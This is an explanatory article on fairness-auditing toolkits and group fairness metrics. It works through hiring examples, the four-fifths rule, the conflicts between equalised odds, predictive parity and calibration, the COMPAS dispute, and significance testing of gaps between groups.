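# Fairness toolkits and the limits of auditing AI systems by metrics

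## What a fairness audit examines and what the toolkits provide

A fairness toolkit is a software library that computes fairness metrics on a model's outputs, such as the share of men and the share of women whom a hiring model shortlists. It often includes methods to reduce the gaps it finds. Companies and university groups released the best-known toolkits in 2018 and 2019, during a public debate over face-analysis software that misjudged darker-skinned women and over COMPAS, a commercial score of a US defendant's risk of reoffending.

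A fairness audit examines a model, usually with fairness metrics, to find out whether it puts particular groups at a disadvantage. The toolkits only calculate the metrics. People disagree about how much unfairness these metrics can detect, and understanding that disagreement requires knowing what goes into the calculations.

### From application to decision

Suppose a company receives 1,000 applications for an office job and uses a model to decide which of them a recruiter will read. The model's inputs, called features, are each applicant's years of experience, qualifications, earlier job titles and postcode. The model uses these features to compute a score, typically a number between 0 and 1, where a high number indicates a promising candidate.

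The company then needs a rule that turns scores into decisions. It can set a threshold, say 0.6, and advance everyone who reaches it. If its recruiters have time for only 440 applications, it can instead rank all 1,000 and take the top 440, which makes the 440th score the threshold. *Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) describes ranking with a cut-off as common in public policy, where an agency can inspect or assist only a limited number of households.

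Developers train such a model on past cases with a recorded outcome, called the label. The model learns to predict the label, and an auditor counts an error whenever the prediction differs from it. Here the label might be whether experienced recruiters, reading old applications in full, had judged the applicant qualified. Labels can be wrong. If those recruiters undervalued women, a model that copied their judgments perfectly would have no errors by this count.

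A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, on the basis of which the law restricts discrimination. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) also lists caste and religion, and notes that the relevant attributes depend on the application. Deleting the column for sex or race from the data does little to ensure fairness, because other features may be proxies, meaning that they carry information about the protected attribute. A postcode, for example, can be a proxy for race where neighbourhoods are segregated. For this reason, *FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) calls it insufficient at best to omit the attribute and hope for fairness.

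Once the model has made its decisions, an auditor can set each one beside the label. Every applicant falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

- True positive: the label is "qualified" and the model shortlists the applicant.
- False positive: the label is "not qualified" and the model shortlists the applicant anyway.
- False negative: the label is "qualified" and the model rejects the applicant.
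- True negative: the label is "not qualified" and the model rejects the applicant.

Whether false negatives or false positives do the harm depends on what a positive decision means for the person. In hiring, a false negative denies a qualified applicant an interview. When a model picks homes for inspections that can end in fines, the harmful error is a false positive. Saleiro and colleagues therefore advise auditors to watch false negatives where the intervention helps people and false positives where it punishes them.

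### Harms of allocation and harms of service quality

The shortlisting model distributes something scarce, and a group that receives less of it without good reason suffers a harm of allocation. *Fairlearn* (Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that recommended patients for a care programme and was less likely to pick Black patients than white patients of similar health. The paper contrasts this with harms of service quality, where a system works worse for some people than for others, such as a computer vision system with higher error rates on images of women with darker skin than on images of men with lighter skin.

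One system can cause both kinds of harm. If an employer uses software that transcribes some accents poorly in video interviews, applicants with those accents get a worse service. They may also miss out on the job if the errors lower their scores.

Comparing groups works fairly well for these two harms but badly for others. Microsoft's *Fairlearn* (2020), a white paper on the toolkit, also lists systems that reinforce stereotypes, insult people, or leave groups out of view. A translation program that turns a gender-neutral Turkish sentence into "She is a nurse" reinforces a stereotype without denying anyone a resource such as a loan, and the problem may not show up in any error rate. The white paper puts such harms outside the toolkit's scope unless they arise from the first two. It also excludes broader questions of justice and due process.

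### Who audits, and what they can see

Saleiro and colleagues envisioned two kinds of users for their toolkit. Data scientists would audit their own models while choosing between them, and policymakers would audit a finished model before accepting it, then again at intervals to check whether it had become less fair in use. Today, firms hired by a developer or employer also conduct audits, as do people with no connection to either. What each auditor can establish depends heavily on the data they can access.

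Developers have the most access, since they can see the features, training data, scores, and threshold, and can rerun the model freely. But they may never have collected applicants' race or disability, and if they sell the model to employers, they may not learn whom those employers hired.

A hired auditor sees what the client hands over. The client doesn't have to hand over the model, since Aequitas and similar tools can work from a file of decisions, labels and group memberships. But the client can choose which jobs and months the file covers, and an auditor who accepts the file is also accepting those choices.

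Journalists, academics and campaigners usually have no access to a system's internals. They can send their own inputs to a product and study the outputs, as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did with photographs and commercial face-analysis software in the Gender Shades project, or they can work from records, as the news organisation ProPublica did with COMPAS scores and later arrests. An outsider who has decisions and group membership but no labels can compare how often each group is selected, but cannot count false positives or false negatives. An outsider who can submit inputs freely can also run a counterfactual test, which changes only the protected attribute, or a signal of it such as a name, and compares the two outputs.

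### The main toolkits

Five toolkits recur in the literature, though many more exist. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025) studied 13 fairness libraries and found 204 public code repositories that actually used at least one of them.

AI Fairness 360, from IBM, was the broadest collection at its launch. Bellamy and colleagues put techniques from eight published papers into one package, with more than 71 metrics and nine algorithms for reducing gaps between groups. The toolkit can also measure a dataset before anyone trains a model on it, by comparing how often each group has the favourable label. The project joined a Linux Foundation body for open-source AI in September 2020 (LF AI, 2020).

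Fairlearn started at Microsoft in May 2018 as code to accompany a research paper on one method of reducing gaps. Microsoft says that when some of the paper's authors tried to apply the method in industry, they found that practitioners had more basic problems to solve first and that a common need was simply to assess a model. Measurement then became a central part of the toolkit. The project has governed itself independently of Microsoft since 2021.

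Aequitas came out of the University of Chicago in the same month, with a web application for people who do not program. Early users, both data scientists and policymakers, complained that they got lost among the metrics, so the team worked with policymakers on a decision tree that leads from the real-world problem to a suitable metric. *Aequitas Flow* (2024) extended the toolkit, which had only supported audits, with methods for reducing gaps and for running experiments on them.

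Google built the other two. One is the What-If Tool, a visual interface that needs no code, which Wexler introduced in *The What-If Tool* (2018). A user can edit one person's data and watch the prediction change, or find the most similar person in the dataset who got the opposite result. In Wexler's demonstration on US census data, the model predicted earnings above $50,000 for one person and below $50,000 for another who had a different occupation and was slightly different in age. Wexler calls this nearest neighbour a "counterfactual", but comparing the two people is not a counterfactual test, because they may differ in any attribute and the protected one may play no part. A longer paper by Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, also called *The What-If Tool* (2019), covers the tool's use at several organisations.

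Fairness Indicators, from Google's machine-learning library TensorFlow, is closer to a standard reporting tool. Google (2019) released it in beta to help teams take "a first step" towards identifying unjust impacts. According to the TensorFlow guide, it reports metrics for each subgroup at several thresholds at once, with confidence intervals.

| Toolkit | Maker and year | Inputs | Outputs | Present state |
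|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fairness 360 | IBM, 2018 | Dataset with features, labels and protected attributes; a second copy with predictions | Metrics with explanations; altered data or predictions | Version 0.6.1, April 2024 |
| Fairlearn | Microsoft, 2018; independent since 2021 | Labels, predictions, group membership | Table of metrics by group; adjusted models | Version 0.14.0, June 2026 |
| Aequitas | University of Chicago, 2018 | One table of labels, scores and attributes | Audit report and plots; adjusted models since 2024 | Version 1.0.0, January 2024; code changes in January 2026 |
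| Fairness Indicators | Google, 2019 | Model evaluation data with labels, thresholds and subgroups | Metrics by subgroup with confidence intervals | Among the notable libraries that Souligne and Subbian list in 2026 |
| What-If Tool | Google, 2018 | A model and a dataset | Interactive charts, edited cases, confusion matrices by group | Notebook version 1.8.1, still the newest in November 2026 |

Fairlearn has had a steady run of recent releases, unlike AI Fairness 360. The *fairlearn* page on piwheels, a Python package repository, dates the last two to October 2025 and June 2026, and Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* already has an entry for version 0.15.0. The latest release on piwheels' *aif360* page dates from 8 April 2024, and PyPI, the main Python package index, had nothing newer in October 2026.

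Work on Aequitas has continued since its 1.0.0 release. Safety CLI's *Aequitas* page dates that version to 30 January 2024, but Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, shows work on the code two years later. For the What-If Tool, the last code change that Ecosyste.ms had logged by April 2025 was from September 2024. An old release may still work, since the formula for a selection rate does not change, but someone has to update the toolkit when the packages it depends on change.

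### One run, from predictions to a table

Of the 1,000 applicants in the earlier example, suppose 600 are men and 400 are women. Half of each group is labeled qualified, and the model has shortlisted 440 applicants in total. The figures are invented, but the procedure is ordinary.

The auditor prepares a table with one row per applicant. In the layout on PyPI's *Aequitas* page, the first column after the row number holds the label, the next holds the model's output, and each further column holds one protected attribute. A qualified woman the model rejected has a label of 1, an output of 0 and "female" in the column for sex. Fairlearn takes the same information as three lists, named `y_true`, `y_pred` and `sensitive_features`, together with the metrics the auditor wants.

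The software splits the rows by group, counts the four cells within each group, and works out the rates from the counts. Weerts and colleagues call this disaggregated evaluation. For the invented employer it produces the following:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| True positives | 240 | 120 |
| False positives | 60 | 20 |
| False negatives | 60 | 80 |
| True negatives | 240 | 180 |
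| Share shortlisted (selection rate) | 50% | 35% |
| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 80% | 60% |
| Share of unqualified applicants shortlisted | 20% | 10% |
| Share of decisions that match the label | 80% | 75% |

The model's predictions match the labels for 78% of the 1,000 applicants. A developer who checked only that figure would miss that the model rejects 40% of qualified women, compared with 20% of qualified men.

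The table does not show what caused a gap. The model may rely on a proxy for gender, such as an unbroken career, or the training data may have included too few women. Microsoft's white paper treats this uncertainty as normal because causes overlap and reinforce one another, so it defines unfairness by its effects on people and leaves the causes open. This definition lets an auditor measure a gap without a theory of its cause, but the measurement does not explain the gap.

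Some toolkits also help reduce the gap between groups by altering the data before training, adding a fairness constraint during training, or setting a different threshold for each group afterwards. Microsoft cautions that to use separate thresholds, a company must know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, but it may not have that information or the law may forbid using it.

Newer toolkits address gaps in the older ones. In *seeBias*, Ning, Ma and colleagues (2025) note that AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn do not directly implement fairness checks based on calibration. A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match actual frequencies, so about 30% of the people with a predicted risk of 30% should turn out to have the outcome. They ran this check on a simple model they had trained on the COMPAS data and found that the model overestimated the risk for Black women.

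Souligne and Subbian object that the established tools largely compare one attribute at a time, so they can miss a disadvantage specific to, say, Black women. In a model that predicted glaucoma surgery from US health records, they found larger gaps between combinations of race and gender than between races or genders alone. The share of true cases the model caught differed by 33 percentage points between combined groups. However, in a follow-up analysis that accounted for patients' other characteristics, the disparities were consistent with chance.

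The complaint is somewhat too strong for Fairlearn, which can split the data by any grouping it receives, including a column that combines race and sex. The harder problem is that combined groups are small, and rates from a handful of people are unstable. FairLogue therefore lets the user drop any group below a minimum size, but the audit then doesn't examine the people in those groups.

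## Comparing groups: selection rates, error rates and the four-fifths rule

In the earlier example, half of the men and half of the women were qualified, so a gap in shortlisting had to come from the model's errors. Real groups often differ in their base rates, the share of each group that has the outcome the model predicts. When base rates differ, the same decisions can pass one common fairness metric and fail another.

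Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. The labels mark 500 applicants in group A and 300 in group B as qualified. In both groups, the model shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): qualified, shortlisted | 400 | 240 |
| False positives (FP): unqualified, shortlisted | 100 | 140 |
| False negatives (FN): qualified, rejected | 100 | 60 |
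| True negatives (TN): unqualified, rejected | 400 | 560 |
| Selection rate: (TP + FP) / everyone | 50% | 38% |
| True positive rate (TPR): TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR): FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 20% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value (PPV): TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 63% |

The decisions match the labels for 80% of applicants in each group, so an auditor who compared only accuracy would find no gap. Most of the metrics below compare one of the four rates in the table between groups. In the formulas, Y is the label (1 for qualified), D is the decision (1 for shortlisted), and P(D = 1 | A) is the share of group A's applicants who are shortlisted. Adding a condition after the bar narrows the group, so P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) is the share of group A's qualified applicants who are shortlisted.

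### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

An auditor can compare the selection rates by subtracting or by dividing:

- Selection-rate difference: P(D = 1 | A) − P(D = 1 | B) = 0.50 − 0.38 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.
- Impact ratio: P(D = 1 | B) / P(D = 1 | A) = 0.38 / 0.50 = 0.76.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, means that groups have equal selection rates, so the difference between the rates is 0 and their ratio is 1. These figures can show how an employer divides interviews between groups, and they require no labels.

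The four-fifths rule sets a threshold for the impact ratio. The EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, issued it with three other federal agencies in guidelines on hiring procedures. Under the rule, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, a measured disadvantage in selection. The model's impact ratio of 0.76 falls below this threshold. Raghavan and Kim (2024) stress in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the agencies meant the ratio as a rule of thumb for enforcement, never as a legal test. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

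An employer can meet the four-fifths rule without improving the model. It could raise the ratio to 0.8 by shortlisting 20 more people from group B, whether or not they are qualified, or by rejecting 25 more people from group A, which would not help anyone in group B.

The ratio also depends on who applies. If a recruitment drive brought in 250 more applicants from group B, all of them unqualified, the model would shortlist 50 of them at its usual rate for unqualified applicants. Group B would have 430 people on the shortlist instead of 380, yet its selection rate would fall to 34% and the impact ratio to 0.69. Under the guidelines, a gap large enough to break the rule may not be adverse impact if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. A smaller gap can still count if the employer discouraged a group from applying.

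In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raised two objections to demographic parity, crediting both to earlier work by Dwork and colleagues. One is that an employer can achieve it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each. *Classification*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, adds that the carelessly chosen hires then do worse in the job, which gives their group a poor track record.

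The other objection is that even a perfect model fails demographic parity when base rates differ. A model that shortlisted every qualified applicant and nobody else would take 500 people from group A and 300 from group B, for an impact ratio of 0.60. That is lower than the 0.76 of the model that makes mistakes, so a low ratio does not by itself show that a model makes errors about group B.

This second objection relies on the labels, which may reflect the recruiters' own bias. Some people also defend demographic parity on the grounds that every group has an equal claim to the resource, an argument that has nothing to do with prediction.

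### When a ratio and a difference disagree

Whether selection rates are divided or subtracted can change which employer looks worse. Raghavan and Kim compare a very selective employer, which hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, with a lenient one, which hires 90% and 73%. The table adds the model from the example and a last column showing the lower rejection rate divided by the higher one.

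| | Selection rates | Difference | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective employer | 2% and 1.5% | 0.5 points | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Lenient employer | 90% and 73% | 17 points | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Model in the example | 50% and 38% | 12 points | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Only the selective employer breaks the four-fifths rule, but with 1,000 applicants in each group, its gap is 5 people, while the lenient employer's is 170. Raghavan and Kim think it is hard to judge either case without knowing the job and the procedure, but they doubt that the selective employer poses the more serious threat to equal opportunity.

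Comparing rejection rates instead of selection rates reverses the order of the two employers. The lenient employer rejects 27% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants, so Black applicants are 2.7 times as likely to be rejected. The selective employer rejects nearly everyone, so its rejection rates for the two groups are almost identical. The model in the example would go from failing the four-fifths rule to passing it, since 50% divided by 62% is 0.81. The difference between the model's rates for the two groups is 12 percentage points whichever outcome the auditor counts.

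This matters most when the decision is rare and unwelcome. If a welfare office investigates 1% of one group and 3% of another, the second group faces three times the risk of investigation, but the shares not investigated are 99% and 97%, a ratio of 0.98. If an auditor publishes the two investigation rates, readers can make both comparisons.

### Error rates

A qualified applicant in group B has little use for the overall selection rate. She wants to know whether she has the same chance as a qualified applicant in group A, and the true positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, group), gives that chance. Hardt and colleagues call a model's decisions fair in the sense of equal opportunity if this rate is the same in both groups:

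P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) = P(D = 1 | Y = 1, B)

The false positive rate, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, group), is the chance that an unqualified applicant is selected. In hiring, a rejected candidate might care about it, because a higher rate in the other group means that group's unqualified applicants are treated more leniently. The rate matters far more when the "positive" decision is a punishment.

Equalised odds requires both rates to match across groups. When they do, an auditor who knows an applicant's label cannot predict the decision any better by also knowing the applicant's group. The model in the example meets this requirement exactly, with rates of 80% and 20% in both groups.

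A perfectly accurate model always satisfies equalised odds, but not always demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalised odds moves the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker. Suppose an employer has little data on group B and its model recognises qualified people there less reliably. To equalise the error rates, the employer has to accept a level of performance that the model can reach in both groups, giving up some accuracy in group A. It can regain that accuracy by collecting better data on group B.

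Critics reply that, until the better data arrives, the employer is deliberately making worse decisions about group A than it could. *Classification* records this complaint and answers that error rates show whom misclassification harms, which is a particular concern when the errors fall on groups already badly off.

### Precision and calibration

The recruiter who receives the shortlist has a different concern: how many of these people are worth interviewing? Precision, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, group), gives the share, and predictive parity requires it to be equal:

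P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, B)

The model fails here because 80% of the shortlisted applicants in group A are qualified, compared with 63% in group B. A recruiter who noticed this over a few rounds of hiring would have reason to trust the model less about group B, and perhaps to read those applications more sceptically. So a model with identical error rates for both groups can still lead the person using it to treat them differently.

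Calibration applies the same idea to the score, S, before anyone sets a threshold. A score is calibrated within a group if P(Y = 1 | S = s, group) = s for every value s. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a slightly looser definition, which requires each score to correspond to the same probability of Y = 1 in both groups, but not to equal that probability. The difference is mostly cosmetic, because replacing each score with its corresponding probability turns the looser property into the stricter one.

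The example's decisions could have come from a calibrated score. Suppose the model gave only four scores and the employer shortlisted everyone with 0.4 or more:

| Score | Group A: applicants | of whom qualified | Group B: applicants | of whom qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 500 | 400 | 220 | 176 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 160 | 64 |
| 0.20 | 500 | 100 | 220 | 44 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 16 |

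Every score is accurate in each group that receives it, but predictive parity fails because group B's shortlist includes 160 people with a score of 0.40 and group A's includes none. Calibration therefore does not guarantee predictive parity, as Chouldechova points out.

The cutoff also determines which metrics the model passes. If the employer raised it to 0.8, precision would be 80% in both groups and predictive parity would hold. But the model would shortlist only 59% of the qualified applicants in group B, compared with 80% in group A, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.44. If the employer lowered the cutoff to 0.2, the model would shortlist everyone in group A and 60% of group B. The impact ratio is thus 0.44, 0.76 or 0.60 depending on the cutoff, and an audit at a single cutoff measures only one of these. Raghavan and Kim warn that an employer could pick a cutoff that happens to even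 out the selection rates while the ranking still favours one group. That group would regain its advantage if later interviewers looked at the ranking.

A good calibration result is also weak evidence that a developer has worked on fairness. Ordinary training tends to produce calibration within groups if the model can infer group membership from its inputs. *Classification* demonstrates this with a standard model that predicts income from US census data. Without any fairness method, the model's scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for men and women.

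### Why the metrics conflict

The conflict between equalised odds and predictive parity follows from the way the four cells fit together. Let p be a group's base rate. Out of everyone in the group, a share p × TPR are true positives and a share (1 − p) × FPR are false positives. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two, so the number of false positives per true positive is (1 − PPV) / PPV. Therefore:

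(1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR) = (1 − PPV) / PPV

Solving for the false positive rate gives the formula that Chouldechova published, in which she writes the true positive rate as one minus the false negative rate:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

For group A, this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. For group B, p / (1 − p) is only 0.43, so the middle term has to rise to 0.58 to keep the result at 0.2, which corresponds to a precision of 63%. If group B's precision and true positive rate were both 80%, its false positive rate would have to be 8.6%. Group B cannot have both a 20% false positive rate and 80% precision, because its 140 false positives would require 560 true positives and only 300 people in the group are qualified.

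Chouldechova showed that if a model satisfies predictive parity and the base rates differ, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups. A model with no false positives is an exception, even if it is not perfect. For example, a model that shortlisted 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and no one else would have a precision of 100% and equal error rates in both. *Classification* therefore states the theorem for models with a false positive rate above zero.

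Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about scores. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, as defined above.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

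A score can satisfy all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of its qualified applicants and x that of its unqualified applicants, and suppose x and y are the same in both groups. If the score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to its number of qualified applicants, so p × y + (1 − p) × x = p. This rearranges to (1 − p) × x = p × (1 − y). If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only if x = 0 and y = 1, so every unqualified applicant scores 0 and every qualified applicant scores 1.

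Equal base rates make the three conditions achievable but do not guarantee them. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a score can meet all three by assigning everyone the base rate, though such a score is useless for telling people apart. In the earlier example, men and women had equal base rates, but the model's true positive rates still differed between them.

They also proved an approximate version: a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are close to equal or the prediction is close to perfect. The theorem as they state it gives no figure for how small the gaps between groups can get in a particular case. It applies whether a computer or a person assigns the scores, so replacing the model with human judges would not remove the conflict between the conditions.

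Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem does not rule out equal error rates for a calibrated model at a single cutoff. The calibrated score in the table above satisfies equalised odds at a cutoff of 0.4. This is consistent with the theorem because its balance conditions concern average scores, not decisions. Those averages do differ, with qualified applicants averaging 0.68 in group A and 0.59 in group B.

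Demographic parity conflicts with the other criteria as well. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If two groups have different base rates but the same error rates, their selection rates can match only when TPR equals FPR, which makes the model no better than a lottery at identifying qualified people. Equal selection rates also conflict with predictive parity. To shortlist half of group B, the employer would have to select 500 people from a group with only 300 qualified members, so precision there could not exceed 60%.

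### The dispute over COMPAS

These results came out of a public argument about COMPAS, the commercial score of reoffending risk. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), ProPublica reporters obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with later criminal records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, so a positive decision here is bad for the person.

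| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Share with a medium or high score | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the score was biased. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have had a low score.

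Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that the score was about equally predictive for both races and that the difference in errors naturally resulted from applying an unbiased rule to groups with different distributions of scores. ProPublica accepted that this would lead to more Black defendants in the higher-risk category, but called it an incomplete account. It quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view and still biased from the defendant's.

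Chouldechova's analysis of the same data showed that both sides' figures were broadly correct. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at the cutoff ProPublica used. Because the groups' base rates differed (51% and 39%), predictive parity made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable. The imbalance persisted at the higher cutoff preferred by some critics, who had blamed it on ProPublica's low one.

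The formula does not determine which gap a court should accept. Suppose COMPAS had kept its 63% precision for Black defendants but flagged few enough of them to lower their false positive rate to the white rate of 23.5%. By the formula, it would have identified only 38% of the Black defendants who were later arrested, compared with 52% of the white defendants who were. A judge worried about public safety and a defendant worried about wrongful detention would weigh that change differently.

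Chouldechova considered a simple sentencing policy in which a high-risk score adds a fixed amount to the penalty. Among defendants who do not reoffend, the average penalty is then higher for Black defendants than for white defendants by that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an addition of 12 months, the difference is about two and a half months. This seems to me the best argument for ProPublica's side, because equal precision does not help the people who serve that time. The argument depends on how the score is used, though. Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets support, and a high score is then closer to a benefit.

 

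Barenstein found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that an error in applying the two-year cutoff had left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's dataset, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error barely changes the false positive rate, which depends only on people with no new arrest, or the false negative rate, which depends only on people with one. Precision depends on both groups, so the extra reoffenders inflate it. Correcting the error therefore affects ProPublica's central finding less than it affects the precision figures. A separate problem is that all of these rates treat an arrest as proof of reoffending.

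### Who chooses the metric

The toolkits compute most of these metrics and leave the choice to the user. The Fairlearn team's reason, given in Microsoft's white paper, is that no single definition of fairness suits every system and setting. In the 2020 version of Fairlearn, users picked the protected attribute and a performance measure from a dashboard. The options included demographic parity, equalised odds and worst-case accuracy, which is the accuracy for the group the model serves worst. In the example, worst-case accuracy is 80% and equalised odds holds exactly, so a vendor could truthfully report two good results for a model that fails the four-fifths rule and predictive parity.

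Leaving the choice of metric to the user is reasonable given the theorems, since a toolkit with one built-in definition would be wrong for many of its users. But readers can learn little from a passing result until they know why the auditor chose that metric, and whether the auditor chose it before or after seeing the numbers. Some toolkits, however, steer users towards the four-fifths ratio. Raghavan and Kim object that developers apply it well beyond employment, the field the agencies wrote it for.

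Raghavan and Kim are more worried about developers treating a metric as a target. Developers of hiring models often test for differences in selection rates, remove the inputs that contribute to them, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. Automated methods go further and search for the most accurate model whose impact ratio stays above 0.8. Either way, the model can pass without the developer learning why the gap arose or what the model now relies on instead. Raghavan and Kim recommend combining selection rates with other measures during development, when the developer still has labels for everyone in the training data.

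Carey and Wu (2022) note in *The Fairness Field Guide* that group statistics offer a guarantee to the average member of a group, but not to an individual or a smaller subgroup within it. Auditors can at least let readers choose their own group metrics by publishing the four cells of the confusion matrix for each group, as ProPublica did. Readers can then calculate the selection rates, error rates and precision at the cutoff used, including any the auditor left out.

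## Telling a real gap from chance: samples, tests and missing data

An auditor computes each group's rate from a sample of applicants, and next month's applicants would give a somewhat different rate. The examples so far left out this variation. Even a complete record of a model's past decisions is a sample if the auditor wants to know how the model will treat future applicants, as auditors usually do.

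Sampling noise is a bigger problem when an auditor compares groups. Fairlearn's *Confidence Interval Estimation* explains that splitting the data leaves fewer people in each group, which makes each rate noisier, and that comparing two rates combines the noise in both. Error rates are affected more than selection rates because they are based on only part of the group. If 30% of a group's 1,000 applicants are qualified, its true positive rate is based on 300 people.

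### A test for two selection rates

With the pooled two-proportion z-test, an auditor can work out how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the sample. The test starts by assuming that both groups have the same true selection rate. The best estimate of that rate, r, comes from putting the groups together:

r = (number selected in A + number selected in B) / (n_A + n_B)

The standard error is the typical size of the gap that chance would then produce, and z is the observed gap measured in standard errors:

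SE = √( r × (1 − r) × (1/n_A + 1/n_B) )

z = (selection rate of A − selection rate of B) / SE

Suppose a model selects 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 39 of 100 from group B. Then r is 0.445, the standard error is 0.070, and z is 0.11 / 0.070, or about 1.6. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen 5% of the time if there were no true gap. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, again assuming no true gap. The table compares this case with two larger samples.

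| | 100 per group | 1,000 per group | 10,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rates | 50% and 39% | 50% and 39% | 50% and 45% |
| Impact ratio | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| z | 1.6 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| p-value | 0.12 | below one in a million | below one in a billion |
| 95% confidence interval for the difference | −3 to 25 points | 7 to 15 points | 4 to 6 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the impact ratio | 0.57 to 1.07 | 0.71 to 0.86 | 0.87 to 0.93 |

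A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. With 100 people per group and rates of 50% and 39%, the model fails the four-fifths rule, but a fair model would show a gap this large about 12% of the time. The model could still be unfair, because the interval also includes a gap of 25 points. If those were the true rates, a test with 100 people per group would detect the gap only about a third of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 320 people per group.

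With 1,000 per group and the same percentages, z is about three times as large, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the gap. However, the z-test compares the gap with zero and doesn't test whether the impact ratio is below 0.8. The interval for that ratio extends to 0.86, so it is still uncertain whether the model would break the four-fifths rule in the long run.

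### Statistical and practical significance

The third model comfortably passes the four-fifths rule, yet its z of about 7 is the highest of the three. The gap is statistically significant, which means only that chance would rarely produce one like it. Its practical significance depends on how big it is and how much it harms people. The gap is 5 percentage points, or 500 fewer people shortlisted out of 10,000, and someone who knows the job and the alternatives has to judge whether that is acceptable.

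Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026) point out in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* that almost any gap becomes statistically significant in a large enough sample. For example, Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, tested four kinds of model on US data about reoffending. The accuracy of the best kind was 0.7 percentage points higher for white people than for Black people, with a test statistic of 14. That statistic is probably too high, because Joshi compared results from 250 overlapping training runs as if they were independent. An ordinary z-test on 250,000 people would give about 4, so even this very small gap would still be highly significant.

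US courts give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule, according to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022). An auditor who reports the gap, its confidence interval and the group sizes lets readers judge whether the gap could be due to chance and whether it is large enough to matter.

The confidence interval should be for the gap itself. Suppose a model selects 50% of one group and 45% of another, with 1,000 people in each. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.6 to 9.4 points (z = 2.2), which excludes zero. But the separate intervals for the two groups, 47% to 53% and 42% to 48%, overlap, which could lead a reader to conclude that there is no real difference. In *A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning* (updated May 2026), Wang calls this the "CI overlap" trap. It arises because the errors in two independent samples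 partly cancel out, so the gap is less uncertain than the separate intervals suggest.

### Small groups and metrics without a formula

The z-test relies on an approximation that is inaccurate when the counts are small. Suppose a model shortlists 6 of 10 men and 1 of 10 women. The z-test gives a p-value of 0.02, but Fisher's exact test, which does not use the approximation, gives 0.06.

Fisher's test treats the number of people shortlisted, 7 of 20, as fixed. There are 77,520 ways to choose 7 people from 20, and in 4,440 of them the split between men and women is at least as lopsided as the real one, in either direction. The p-value is therefore 4,440/77,520, or about 0.057. The two tests' p-values fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold, even though the impact ratio is only 0.17. Fisher's test tends to be conservative with so few people, so it can miss real gaps.

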